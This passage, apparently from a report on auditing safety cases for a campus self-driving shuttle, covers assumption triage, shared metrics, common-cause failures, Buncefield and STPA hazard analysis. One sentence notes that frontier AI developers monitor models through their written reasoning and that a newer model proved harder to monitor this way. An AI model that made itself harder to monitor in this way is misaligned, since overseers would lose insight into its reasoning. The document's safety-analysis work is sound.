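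Leveson replies that checking an assumption occasionally takes little effort, and that design changes or prepared responses can deal with most of the list. She concedes that plausibility can reasonably be seen as a stand-in for likelihood, but thinks people make fewer errors with two categories than with a number or a vague scale from "frequent" to "improbable". This seems right, although choosing between her two categories can still require a judgement of likelihood. A meteorite strike on an aircraft, for example, is physically possible, so calling it impossible in practice is such a judgement. Failing to imagine a cause would also distort a yes-or-no answer as easily as a number. NASA's oversight programme seems to have needed finer grades, since the *ESMD Final Report* includes a four-by-three risk matrix for tracking the risk scores of its leading indicators.

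The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because people can use likelihood either to remove assumptions from the list or only to order them. If a bad estimate removes an assumption, nobody will look at it again until something goes wrong, but if it only moves the assumption down the list, someone will still check it, though less often. Rough likelihoods are therefore acceptable for setting the order and frequency of checks, but a low estimate should not be enough to remove an assumption.

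### A triage for large arguments

These methods fit together as three screens and a final ordering. For each assumption and defeater, the auditor asks the following:

1. **Severity:** what is the worst harm that could follow if the assumption were false or the defeater real, including when a backup had already failed? The auditor removes elements that could not contribute to harm.
2. **Plausibility:** could this happen during the system's life? The auditor asks several people to describe a way, keeps the element if anyone can, and records the reason for every element removed.
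3. **Replacement:** could a design safeguard or a periodic check do the job of a live metric? A periodic check is enough only if the harm that could occur between checks is acceptable.

The remaining elements need a live metric. The auditor ranks single supports first, then pairs, and breaks ties with sensitivity margins where failure rates exist.

All seven of the shuttle's assumptions and defeaters pass the first two screens, because each could plausibly lead to an injury. The third screen separates them:

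| Element | Safeguard or periodic check | Live metric |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Pedestrian numbers | Compare the count with the survey each term | None |
| A2 Test images | Compare new images with the test set each term | None |
| A3 Independent misses | None that works without measuring the fog | Visibility on the route |
| A4 Brake inspections | Shuttle will not start if an inspection is overdue | None |
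| A5 Current map | Notices from the estates office and a monthly drive along the route | None |
| D1 Detection at night | None, unless the evening service stops | Sensor disagreement after dark |
| D2 Falls on board | A limit on normal braking, which does not cover emergency stops | Deceleration |

Three of the seven need a live metric. Visibility is first, because fog can blind both sensors and lead to a pedestrian's death. Deceleration is second, because a standing passenger has only their grip to prevent a fall. Detection at night is third, because the lidar still works in the dark. The safeguards create new assumptions, such as that the lock on A4 works, so someone has to test it from time to time.

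The university's existing metrics don't match the priorities in the triage. The developers already have the data for D1 and D2, although they would have to separate M2 into day and night. The university has no data for the highest-priority assumption, which requires the only new measurement, visibility. A roadside sensor could provide it.

Triaging the assumptions in a large safety case mainly requires people's time. If a team spent fifteen minutes on each of 250 assumptions, it would need about 63 hours, or eight working days. That is reasonable for a safety case that may have taken years to write, but it leaves little time to study any one assumption in depth. The team should probably go through the whole list quickly, then spend longer on the assumptions it proposes to remove.

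There is little evidence about how well any of these methods works at this scale. Jaradat and Punnekkat's fault tree had eleven events, and the Army's plan had 23 assumptions. Staff at a water-treatment plant adopted about a third of the warning signs that one analysis produced. The NASA analysis was the largest example, with 250 risks, but Leveson does not say how many of them were given a metric or whether the choices proved right. She also documented the assumptions behind TCAS without unreasonable effort, but she calls this anecdotal. The longest arguments in Wei and colleagues' experiment were about the same size as the NASA list and would make a good test. Several auditors could rank the assumptions in the same argument to see whether they agreed.

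## When one metric supports many assumptions

A shared metric is a field metric that is the only support for two or more argument elements. For example, M2 (sensor disagreement) is the only support for C2, A2, A3 and D1. An auditor who ranks elements one at a time can miss this shared dependence, because each of the four looks monitored.

### How metrics come to be shared

Sharing usually begins with data that is easy to get. Developers already record what the camera and lidar detect to debug the software, so when a new assumption needs a metric, the sensor log is the easiest source. One pipeline then uploads, time-stamps and stores all the logs. To find out what was really in the road, engineers need labelled images, and Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that a person takes between 5 and 90 minutes to label one. Developers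 can save that time with a labelling model, a neural network that marks the pedestrians in recorded images, but then every metric that needs labels depends on that model.

M2 is the easiest form of sharing to find, one metric for many elements, because its column in the matrix has four marks.

Several metrics that share one data source are harder to notice, because each has its own column. The triage gave D2 (falls on board) its own metric, deceleration, but that comes from the same braking log as M3 (stopping distance). If a hard stop jolts the logger into restarting and it loses the last few seconds of data, both metrics miss the stops that matter most and look better than they should.

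A metric can also depend on the component it checks. Suppose the developers measure the detector's misses by comparing its output with the labelling model's. This works only if the labelling model finds the pedestrians the detector missed. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs, and measured how strongly their errors were linked, from 0 (no link) to 1 (they always err together). Pairs trained on the same images scored 0.71 to 0.74, and pairs trained on different images scored 0.57 to 0.66. Changing the design of one network made almost no difference.

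If the detector and the labelling model each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors correlate at 0.6, the comparison would reveal only about four in ten of the detector's misses, because the labelling model would miss the rest too. The comparison would be weakest for confident mistakes. On the eighth of the images where the two networks were most confident, their errors correlated at 0.99 or more, although wrong labels in the datasets may explain some of this correlation.

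According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), a monitor simpler than the perception system it checks can detect only some of that system's errors, and finding missed objects requires a redundant sensor. When developers of frontier AI monitor a model through the reasoning it writes, they depend on the model they are checking. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's new model was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor and described monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

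### What fog does to M2

M2 depends on the sensors it checks, and the effect is easy to calculate. Let *c* and *l* be the shares of pedestrians that the camera and the lidar miss, and *j* the share that both miss. Then:

M2 = *c* + *l* − 2*j*

A pedestrian whom both sensors miss counts once in *c* and once in *l* but causes no disagreement, so the formula subtracts that pedestrian twice. With the miss rates in the safety case, M2 is 2 per 1,000.

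In the earlier fog example, some existing misses became joint ones, which lowered M2 to 1.8 per 1,000. Real fog would probably also add misses. If it made both sensors miss the same extra pedestrian in every 1,000, *c* and *l* would each rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000, and *j* would rise from one in a million to about one in 1,000. M2 would stay at 2 per 1,000. With 5,000 pedestrians a day, joint misses would go from one every 200 days to five a day. The developers could not fix this with a better threshold, because extra misses shared by both sensors do not change M2.

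It is debatable whether fog behaves like this. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a safety model that relies on a "one sided independence assumption", which is similar to A3. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but argues that they cause different mistakes: the camera misses objects, while the lidar may report ghosts, which are reflections from particles in the air. If so, fog would make the sensors disagree and M2 would rise. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) notes that fog also weakens the lidar's signal, and a weak signal can cause the lidar to miss a pedestrian. Both effects are plausible, so M2 might rise in light fog and fall back in heavy fog, when the risk is greatest. The developers would have to test the sensors to find out.

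In 2008, sensors that were wrong together contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France, during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors that measured the angle of its wings to the oncoming air. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation, someone had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and water entered at least two of them and later froze. Two sensors stopped moving at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal values for cruising flight, according to the aviation website Code7700. The crew did not notice, and they lost control while performing low-speed checks at a fairly low altitude.

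Comparing those two sensors would have shown a difference of 0.4 degrees, too small to cause concern. Adding a third sensor does not always help, because under majority voting two sensors stuck at the same value outvote one that works, and the log would record the working sensor as the probable fault.

### The chance that every metric stays silent

Suppose that four assumptions are false at once and each has its own metric, which has a 0.1 probability of missing the failure. If the misses are independent, the probability that all four failures go undetected is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. If the four assumptions share one metric, that probability is 0.1, a thousand times as high.

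Separate metrics are rarely fully independent, because they may use the same clock, database or labelling model. Reliability engineers account for shared causes of failure with the beta-factor model. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) uses it to study safety equipment on Norwegian oil and gas installations. The model splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part, βλ, that comes from a cause shared with the other components. It assumes that the shared cause makes every component in the group fail.

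For four metrics that are each blind with probability *q*, the probability that all four stay silent is approximately:

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)⁴

If a tenth of each metric's blindness has a shared cause, then β is 0.1 and the result is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or about 0.01. That is ten times better than a single shared metric, but a hundred times worse than the independent calculation suggests. The shared part accounts for nearly all of the result, so a fifth metric with the same shared cause would lower it by less than 1%. Once β exceeds about 0.001, reducing what the metrics have in common helps more than adding another metric.

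The model also assumes that each metric misses violations at random, but M2 does not. When fog makes A3 false, it also keeps M2 from detecting the violation, so the probability that M2 gives no warning could be close to 1.

### Estimating beta

Analysts usually estimate β with a checklist or from failure records. The checklist in IEC 61508 has about 40 questions, on topics such as physical separation and staff training, and gives a value between 1% and 10% for sensors. An older checklist by Humphreys allows values from 0.01% to 30%. This wider range would put the probability that all four metrics are silent between 0.0001 and 0.03.

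Records are better evidence, but they need interpretation. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. Among 346 level transmitters, they found 54 dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected. Thirteen of these happened in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. The simplest estimate of β is 13 out of 54, or 24%. Counting each shared event as only two failures gives 13%. A third method, which assumes the transmitters work in groups of nine, gives 18%. The beta-factor model fits these records badly because a shared cause often disables only some members of a group.

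Across all the equipment they studied, Hauge and colleagues suggest values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. They conclude that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. The results also varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment.

| β | Where the value comes from | Probability that all four metrics stay silent |
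|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 0.0001 |
| 1% | Lowest checklist value for sensors in IEC 61508 | 0.001 |
| 10% | Highest checklist value for sensors in IEC 61508 | 0.01 |
| 24% | Highest estimate for the level transmitters | 0.024 |
| 100% | One shared metric | 0.1 |

These values describe valves, detectors and transmitters. Metrics calculated from the same logs probably have more in common than two valves do, so an auditor who applies these values to metrics should treat 10% as optimistic.

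Direct measurement is also difficult. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving two subsystems nearly independent takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For the shuttle, where the assumed rate of joint misses is one in a million, that is roughly 3 to 14 million pedestrians, depending on the confidence required. At 5,000 pedestrians a day, collecting the data would take 18 months to seven and a half years, and it would require another way to identify the pedestrians both sensors missed.

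### Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. After the criminal trials, Britain's regulators for major accident hazards, the COMAH Competent Authority, set out the causes in *Buncefield*.

Tank 912 had a gauge that measured the fuel level, displayed it in the control room and triggered three alarms at successively higher levels. At 3.05 a.m. the gauge stuck while the tank was still filling. The display stayed at its last reading, which was below all three alarm levels, so none of the alarms could sound. The supervisors normally relied on these alarms to know when to act. A separate switch, set above the alarms, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves, but it also failed. Petrol started to spill at 5.37, and the explosion came just after 6.01.

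The tank had four alarms, but three depended on the same gauge. That gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and did not always record the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck.

The switch failed for a different reason. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without it.

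Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is what exposes several components to the same kind of failure. At Buncefield, the stuck gauge and the switch with the missing padlock were linked in this way. The same contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site had no effective system for recording faults in either. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the weakness of each system had increased reliance on the other, and that management had failed to scrutinise their combined unreliability. An auditor who looked only for shared hardware would have judged the gauge and the switch independent.

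### Adding a second data source

Other data could have exposed the faulty gauge reading at Buncefield. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the level did not match the filling data. The supervisors also had no access to the pipeline's flow readings. The regulators give two flow rates for the pipeline shortly before the explosion. At the lower rate, 550 cubic metres an hour, the tank should have gained about 90,000 litres every ten minutes if all the fuel was going into it. Comparing this with the display could have revealed the fault more than two hours before the petrol spilled.

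For the shuttle, the most useful second source is the roadside visibility sensor from the triage, because it does not need to detect a pedestrian. It should have a different maintenance team and its own connection to the control room, or it could fail along with the sensor logs. However, Hauge and colleagues warn that as the number of device types grows, technicians become less familiar with each one and may make more mistakes.

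The developers should also collect data from each sensor before the software combines the readings. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for combining sensor data can hide a degraded input without identifying the faulty sensor, so a metric based on the combined output could look normal for a long time after a sensor degrades.

### Injecting faults

Another way to check a metric is to cause the failure deliberately and see whether the metric changes. On a foggy morning, the developers could close the route and pull a dummy across it thirty times. Because they know the dummy is there, they can identify a joint miss without a sensor. If fog makes both sensors miss the same pedestrian one time in ten, thirty runs have about a 96% chance of including at least one joint miss. Thirty clean runs would rule out the worst cases with little effort, but they would not establish a rate of one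 in a million.

Simulated faults allow many more tests. Possenti and colleagues have published software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) at four levels of severity and label every altered frame. The developers could add simulated bad weather to the camera and lidar recordings of the same journey and check whether M2 changes. The routines imitate only the symptoms of a fault, so the result depends on how realistic they are, especially in whether both sensors miss the same pedestrians.

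A test can disable the safeguard it checks. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the type of switch used at Buncefield. Technicians test it by raising a lever to simulate a high level, and it is critical that they put the lever back afterwards. Every test that injects a fault should therefore end with a check that the metric is working again on real data.

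### Testing the columns

The simplest remedy needs only the matrix. The auditor hides each column in turn and notes which elements have no remaining indicator. Repeating this for each data source reveals dependencies between indicators in separate columns. The table below applies the test to the shuttle, including the metrics and checks that the triage added.

| Source that fails | Metrics and checks lost | Elements with nothing left |
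|---|---|---|
| Sensor logs | M2 by day and by night, pedestrian counts, new camera images | C2, A1, A2, D1 |
| Braking log | M3, deceleration | C3, D2 |
| Incident reports | M1 | C1 |
| Control room call log | M4 | C4 |
| Visibility sensor | Visibility | A3, because M2 can miss fog |
| Estates office notices | Map notices | None, because the monthly drive remains |

The triage reduced the shuttle's dependence on M2 but not on the sensor logs. A1, which had no metric before, now has a check that relies on the same logs as C2, A2 and D1, so a fault in the logging software would still affect four elements. Only A5, the assumption that the map is current, has two checks that do not share a source. The university could most easily improve A1, by asking a student to count pedestrians by hand one day each term.

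### When sharing makes sense

Sharing a metric has advantages, and an auditor should not try to eliminate it. Hauge and colleagues explain that a single oil installation may have several hundred safety functions, so operators monitor groups of similar equipment and assume that each function meets its target if its group does. Pooling also provides enough data to estimate a failure rate. From 54 failures spread over 346 transmitters, operators could learn almost nothing about any one transmitter. However, a good group average can hide poor performance at one location.

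A shared metric can also give early warning of several different problems. For example, vibration can shift the camera and lidar out of alignment. Each sensor's data might still look normal, but the two sensors would place the same pedestrian in different positions, and M2 would probably rise. M2 would also rise if the camera performed worse at night or met pedestrians unlike those in the test images. The developers would know to investigate, even though they could not tell which assumption had failed.

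Sharing a metric also does not increase the average number of failures that go unnoticed. With four false assumptions and a blindness of 0.1, the average is 0.4 whether the assumptions share a metric or not. Separate metrics usually miss none or one, while a shared metric misses none 90% of the time and all four 10% of the time. If one alarm is enough to start a full review of the argument, separate metrics are much safer. Four independent metrics would be more likely than the shared one to raise no alarm only if they were so neglected that each was blind more than 56% of the time.

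The advantage of a single warning disappears when failures push the metric in opposite directions. If darkness raises the camera's misses from 1 to 1.2 per 1,000, M2 rises to 2.2 and reaches its threshold. If fog then turns one miss in 10,000 pedestrians into a joint miss, M2 falls back to 2.0, the value the safety case predicts, even though two assumptions have failed.

C2, A2 and D1 can reasonably share M2, because M2 would normally rise if any of them failed. A3 should not rely on M2, because M2 would stay the same or drop if A3 failed.

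## Checking the indicator set against hazard analysis and field surprises

The matrix shows which elements of the safety argument have no metric, but it can't show elements the argument omits, and indicators derived from the argument will miss them too. To find these omissions, the auditor needs information from outside the argument. The two sources are a second analysis of how the shuttle could hurt people, by a team that has not read the argument, and the accidents and near misses in service that nobody expected.

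### What makes the second analysis independent

The second team will also make mistakes, so the aim is for its mistakes to differ from the first team's. Whether they differ depends on the people, the method and the documents.

People who work together often share beliefs about a system. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, while operators were warming it with liquid ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that everyone believed the ethylbenzene would not react with the reactor's catalyst pellets. Scientists had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets changed over time and nobody tested them again. If the designers had asked the operators to check the hazard analysis, the operators would probably have agreed with the false assumption, while an outsider might have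 asked how old the test was.

The method matters because indicators derived from a hazard analysis can cover only the causes that the analysis considers, as Leveson observes of earlier work on leading indicators. If the second team also started from the top claim and broke it down, it could easily arrive at C2, C3 and C4 again.

Both teams can miss the same hazard if they rely on the same documents. If the route description omits the loading bay behind the library, neither team will think about reversing vans. The second team should therefore ride the route as well as read the drawings, manuals and workshop records. It should finish its own list before it sees the safety argument. It will need to ask the developers factual questions, but the answers will reveal less than the argument would.

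These precautions don't catch every mistake. Leveson notes that people easily identify simple, dramatic events but have trouble with causes that build up slowly. Two independent teams could both overlook a hedge that grows a little every month until it hides a crossing.

### The cross-check with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed from the idea that safety is a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or software, gives commands on the basis of a model of the system's current state, and feedback keeps that model up to date. STPA analysts look for dangerous commands, including those from controllers that are working exactly as designed. For the audit, the work has six steps:

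1. Agree on the losses, meaning the outcomes that must not happen. For the shuttle, this is an injury to anyone, on board or outside.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. The shuttle could be too close to a pedestrian, change speed too sharply for standing passengers, or move while somebody is in the doorway.
3. Draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. The remote operator commands the shuttle's software, the software commands the brakes, motor and doors, and the cameras send video back to the operator.
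4. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe. A controller can fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon.
5. For each unsafe command, describe causal scenarios, meaning the ways it could come about.
6. Write down the assumption that rules out each scenario.

In many scenarios, a controller has a wrong picture of the system. Leveson (2013), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, describes an overflow at Whiting, where an operator had closed the intake valve of a carbon dioxide tank. The control board and the flow meter showed nothing going in, and the alarm for the rising level was broken, so the operator did not know that the tank was filling.

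Two working components can also conflict. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) analyses an automatic emergency braking system in which one controller applies the brakes and sends a separate status signal to the controller that sets the car's speed. If that signal went missing, the speed controller could keep accelerating while the brakes were on.

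An STPA of the shuttle might produce these scenarios, among others:

| Unsafe command | How it could come about | Assumption that rules it out | Element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software does not brake for a pedestrian | Fog blinds both sensors | The sensors miss pedestrians independently | A3 |
| Software brakes too late | The university has moved a crossing | The map is current | A5 |
| Software brakes too hard | The lidar reports an object that is not there | Braking does not throw standing passengers | D2 |
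| Software releases the brakes too soon | A pedestrian steps behind a parked van and the software stops tracking them | A pedestrian who disappears from view has left the road | None |
| Operator tells the shuttle to go while someone is in front of it | The video is three seconds old | The operator sees the road as it is now | None |
| Software starts the motor too early | The door sensor misses a hand | The door sensor detects anyone in the doorway | None |

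### Matching the results to the matrix

The auditor compares the STPA results with the matrix in both directions. From STPA to matrix, the last three assumptions have no row and therefore no metric. The assumption about the video reveals a weakness in C4, which covers only how fast the operator answers. An operator who replied in four seconds with a dangerous instruction would satisfy C4. The doors do not appear in the argument, although people pass through them at every stop.

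Conversely, the six scenarios do not account for A1, A2, A4 or D1. A4 and D1 expose gaps in the STPA, and the STPA team should add a scenario for each. If technicians skip inspections (A4), the shuttle can stop too late even when the software commands the brakes correctly, and darkness (D1) can delay the command itself. The other two are outside the method's scope. Braking does not become unsafe because more people walk the route (A1) or because the test images were unrepresentative (A2). These assumptions support the predicted injury rate and the test evidence, so the auditor should keep them even though the STPA team would probably never have listed them.

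Matching assumptions takes judgement, and a reasonable rule is to match two only if the same events would make both false. Under this rule, "the map is current" does not match "the shuttle can locate the crossings", because the second would also be false if the shuttle lost its position on a correct map.

The comparison can also reveal a safety use for a metric that had none in the matrix, such as on-time arrivals (M5). Leveson lists production pressure among the deeper causes of accidents. An STPA team that considered this might describe an operator who clears the shuttle to proceed without proper checks because the contract rewards punctuality. A sudden improvement in M5 would then be worth investigating, though it would be weak evidence on its own.

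Each new assumption goes through the same triage as the rest, and any that needs a live metric also needs a place to measure it. Gautham and colleagues use three kinds of monitor, placed where each type of cause arises. Data monitors check what the sensors and controllers send, network monitors check the links between components, and functional monitors check that a controller's output suits its input. For the operator's video, a network monitor could time the delay on the link, and a functional monitor could log each time the operator says "go" while the shuttle's sensors report an obstacle. Gautham and colleagues evaluated their monitors by injecting hazards into a simulated braking system, not in cars on the road.

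### Failure modes, bow ties and HAZOP

Most older methods of hazard analysis are designed to find things that break. In a failure-mode analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. For the shuttle, they would identify a dead camera, a stuck brake and a broken door sensor. They would probably miss the hazard of a pedestrian hidden behind the van, because software that stops tracking a hidden pedestrian may be working as its designers intended.

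Bow-tie diagrams are better at showing how safeguards work together, but engineers have to think of an initiating event before they can draw it, and they usually assume that a barrier helps unless it fails. At Moerdijk, an automatic protection system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. The system worked as designed, but it trapped gas in the reactor while the pressure rose. Bow ties can also be a poor independent check on the safety argument. In NASA's AdvoCATE, engineers link the two directly, so an omission in one is likely to be in the other.

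Chemical plants often use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers deviations from normal operation, such as no flow in a pipe. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison at a fertiliser plant, where separate expert teams applied HAZOP and STPA to the same carbon dioxide removal system. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement to shut off a gas valve in one situation, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire without knowing about it, with less than half as many people and less than half the time. The researchers list eleven kinds of problem that the HAZOP did not adequately consider. One is common causes that defeat assumptions about redundancy and independence, which is the problem with A3.

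This result is weaker evidence for STPA than it seems. When the researchers made the comparison, the HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire, so it could not do better than STPA on that point. Leveson, who developed STPA, describes in detail what the HAZOP team missed but does not list anything that the STPA team missed. She also acknowledges that few scientific comparisons exist and that most have weak methods. However, an auditor does not need to know which method is better, only that each finds problems the other misses. The fertiliser study is reasonable evidence that STPA finds software and operator problems that HAZOP misses.

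### The water-treatment study

*EWaSAP* (Dokas, Feehan and Imran, 2013) introduces Early Warning Sign Analysis based on STPA, a method that adds steps to STPA to identify warning signs that people can observe. Analysts decide who outside the system should be told about a hazard, and look for outsiders who might notice trouble first. Then, for each flaw inside the system, they define what would reveal it, who could perceive it and what that person should do.

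*Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis*, which Dokas wrote for Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, describes a trial at a treatment works in Cork that supplies drinking water to 120,000 people. The analysis covered only disinfection with chlorine gas. A control unit reads how much chlorine remains in the water and aims to keep the level near 0.8, raising the gas pressure when the level falls below 0.5 and lowering it when the level exceeds 1.2. A manager supervises the unit using the same readings. If the chlorine monitor reads too high, the unit supplies too little gas and the display still looks normal.

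The analysts found 43 warning signs. Six were already in the plant's safety management system, and all six were instrument readings or alarms, such as a flow meter at zero or a gas pressure outside its range. The other 37 were new. Eighteen concerned whether the chlorine monitor and its cable were working, such as dirt on the sensor, a missing calibration certificate, or more than six months without an independent test. Others concerned people, such as an uncertified installer or a manager with no training records. The works also told nearby consumers to watch for an unusual taste or smell, as an additional sensor.

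The manager and staff accepted all 43 signs as genuine and chose 14 to add to the safety management system, based on their potential effect on the treatment process. Fourteen seems a sensible number for a first list, since staff who had to track every sign would soon stop paying attention.

Staff accepted the signs because they already used them informally in their daily work, so the 37 were new only to the written system. Writing them down is useful for new employees, who lack that experience. But the study cannot show that EWaSAP finds anything experienced staff would miss, and an afternoon of interviews might have produced a similar list. It also cannot show how many signs EWaSAP missed, because no second team analysed the same process by another method. The total is slightly too high, because a chlorine reading below zero and a testing interval over six months each appear twice, under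 different flaws. That leaves at most 41 distinct signs.

EPA reports no follow-up on whether the 14 signs gave earlier warnings or caused false alarms. The trial covered one process at one plant, and the method's developers ran it. It shows that analysts can use STPA to produce a list that staff find credible, but not that the list prevents accidents.

### Estimating what both analyses missed

From two independent lists, an auditor can estimate how many assumptions are on neither. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Software engineers have used it for inspections in which two reviewers look for faults in the same program.

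Suppose the argument for a large system contains 60 assumptions, the hazard analysis produces 50, and 40 are on both lists. The hazard analysts found 40 of the argument's 60, or two thirds. If they also found two thirds of all the assumptions there are, then their 50 is two thirds of 75. In general, if the lists have *a* and *b* entries and share *m*, the estimated total is:

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

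Together the two lists contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different assumptions out of an estimated 75, so about 5 are missing from both. The standard error is about 3, so the total could plausibly be as high as 81, with 11 missing. The estimate also depends on how strictly the auditor matches entries. With 45 matches instead of 40, about 2 assumptions would be missing, and with 35, about 11.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find an assumption because the first team found it. This is false when the teams share blind spots. If a system has 100 assumptions, half of them obvious and half obscure, and two teams each find 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones, then each team lists 50, and 41 are on both lists. The estimated total is 61 and the lists together contain 59, so the auditor would conclude that about 2 are missing, when 41 are. An assumption that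 neither team could have thought of, like the one about the catalyst at Moerdijk, has no effect on any of the three counts.

Teams with different strengths cause the opposite error. Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 assumptions concern hardware and 50 concern software. If one team finds 90% of the hardware assumptions and 30% of the software ones, and the other team does the reverse, each will list 60 of the 100, with 27 on both lists. The estimated total is then 133, which suggests that neither team found 40 of the assumptions, when the true number is 7. The audit deliberately uses a different method for the second analysis, so this error is also likely. Auditors cannot tell from the counts which of the two errors is larger.

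The estimate is therefore more useful for showing that entries may be missing than for showing that the lists are complete. If the two lists had only 10 entries in common, the estimated total would be 300, and the auditor should first check that entries were matched correctly and then commission a third analysis. A large overlap might only mean that the teams think alike. Even a perfect match can mean little. In the Cork case, if the six existing signs were the plant's whole list, EWaSAP found all of them, and the formula gives a total of 43 with no missing signs.

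Events in service can test the estimate, and they do not depend on what either team was able to imagine. Suppose eight assumptions prove false in the first two years, and six of them were among the 70. The lists would then seem to cover about three quarters of the assumptions, which puts the total nearer 93 than 75. Eight events are too few for a firm figure, because the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. Events also mostly reveal assumptions that fail often, so those that rarely fail remain uncounted.

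### Indicators for surprises

Ratiu and colleagues propose what they call meta-indicators, which monitor the indicators themselves. They define eight, and two are about coverage:

- A loss occurs at the level of the whole system, but no indicator lower in the argument has crossed its threshold.
- An indicator for a high-level claim crosses its threshold, but no indicator for a lower-level claim has done so.

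In the first case, people were hurt and the leading indicators gave no warning. For example, a shuttle might hit a cyclist in a month when detection, stopping distance and operator response all looked normal. The second case can occur without a loss. If near misses exceeded their limit in that same month, the developers would know there was a problem that none of their lower-level indicators measured. On a small fleet, the second meta-indicator will be much more useful, because the first might have nothing to detect for years.

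Both meta-indicators depend on the metrics at the top of the argument. If a passenger falls and breaks a wrist, M1 does not change. Unless somebody records the fall as a loss, neither will respond to the type of surprise the shuttle's developers are most likely to have.

Too many indicators can also hide a surprise. Suppose a safety case has 100 lower-level indicators, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm in any month. At least one will cross its threshold in about 87% of months. Most losses would then coincide with some unrelated violation, so the first meta-indicator, read literally, would not count them as surprises. The developers should count only violations in the part of the argument that concerns the loss, within a period fixed in advance.

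A loss can occur without a warning even when no indicator is missing, because C1 allows a certain rate of injuries. One such loss justifies a review, and several in the same part of the argument are good evidence of a gap.

Ratiu and colleagues present the meta-indicators as an incomplete starting point. They did not test them on a fleet and left validation to future work, so the false-alarm rate in practice is unknown. The logic is simple enough that an operator could try it on past incidents, checking which indicators had crossed their thresholds beforehand and how often either meta-indicator would have applied.

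### Collecting reports that fit no category

Organisations first hear of many surprises through someone's remark, which a reporting system with fixed categories cannot record. EPA notes that some Irish water authorities had systems that recorded only the warning signs defined in legislation. Dokas's team built a web-based alternative that let a plant's caretaker choose from a list of known signs or describe any other concern in a text box. The caretaker, a senior engineer, a regulator and a health officer tried it for six months at the Newcastlewest works in County Limerick.

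The users saw the value of sharing warnings, but they used the system less over time and suggested rewards for prompt reports. They worried about receiving too much data, so the developers added a step in which the senior engineer approved or hid each report before the regulators could see it. Some experts also wondered whether a court could use the records after an outbreak, which might make staff cautious about reporting. The approval step reduces the number of reports the regulators receive, but it also lets the person responsible for the plants hide a surprise from them. For the campus shuttle, the university's safety office could read every report, including those the developers consider trivial.

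### Reviewing a surprise

After a field surprise, the developers will want to add the missing metric. An auditor should also find out why the assumption had no effective indicator, because the same reason may have left other gaps in the indicator set.

| What the auditor finds | What to do besides fixing this gap |
|---|---|
| Nobody had listed the assumption | Look for others of the same kind |
| The triage had removed it | Recheck everything removed for the same reason |
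| It was on the list without a metric | Check whether the others without a metric still deserve none |
| Its metric stayed within the threshold | Test the metric on every other element that relies on it |

Suppose the shuttle's door closes on a passenger's hand. The argument has no claim about doors, so the gap belongs in the first row. The developers could just add a door metric, but if they also ask why nobody thought of the doors, they may realise that they had considered injuries only while the shuttle was moving. They would then look for all the hazards at a stop, including wheelchair ramps, kerbs and passengers stepping out into a cycle lane.

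The missing information may already exist elsewhere in the organisation. Leveson reports that the change in the catalyst had caused similar incidents at other Shell installations before Moerdijk, but special conditions at those sites prevented explosions. She asks whether the information ever reached Shell's safety information system, whether the Moerdijk designers failed to look, or whether they knew and thought it did not apply to their plant. Each answer requires a different fix. She suggests that a leading indicator for changes in the catalyst could have controlled the risk.

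A review can also stop too early. *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* (Paltrinieri et al., 2012) uses the 2005 Buncefield explosion as an example of an accident that came from a series of failures at different levels of risk management rather than from one uncommon event. The stuck gauge and the missing padlock were only two of those failures. An auditor who closed the review after finding one missing indicator would have left the fault-recording system unchanged.

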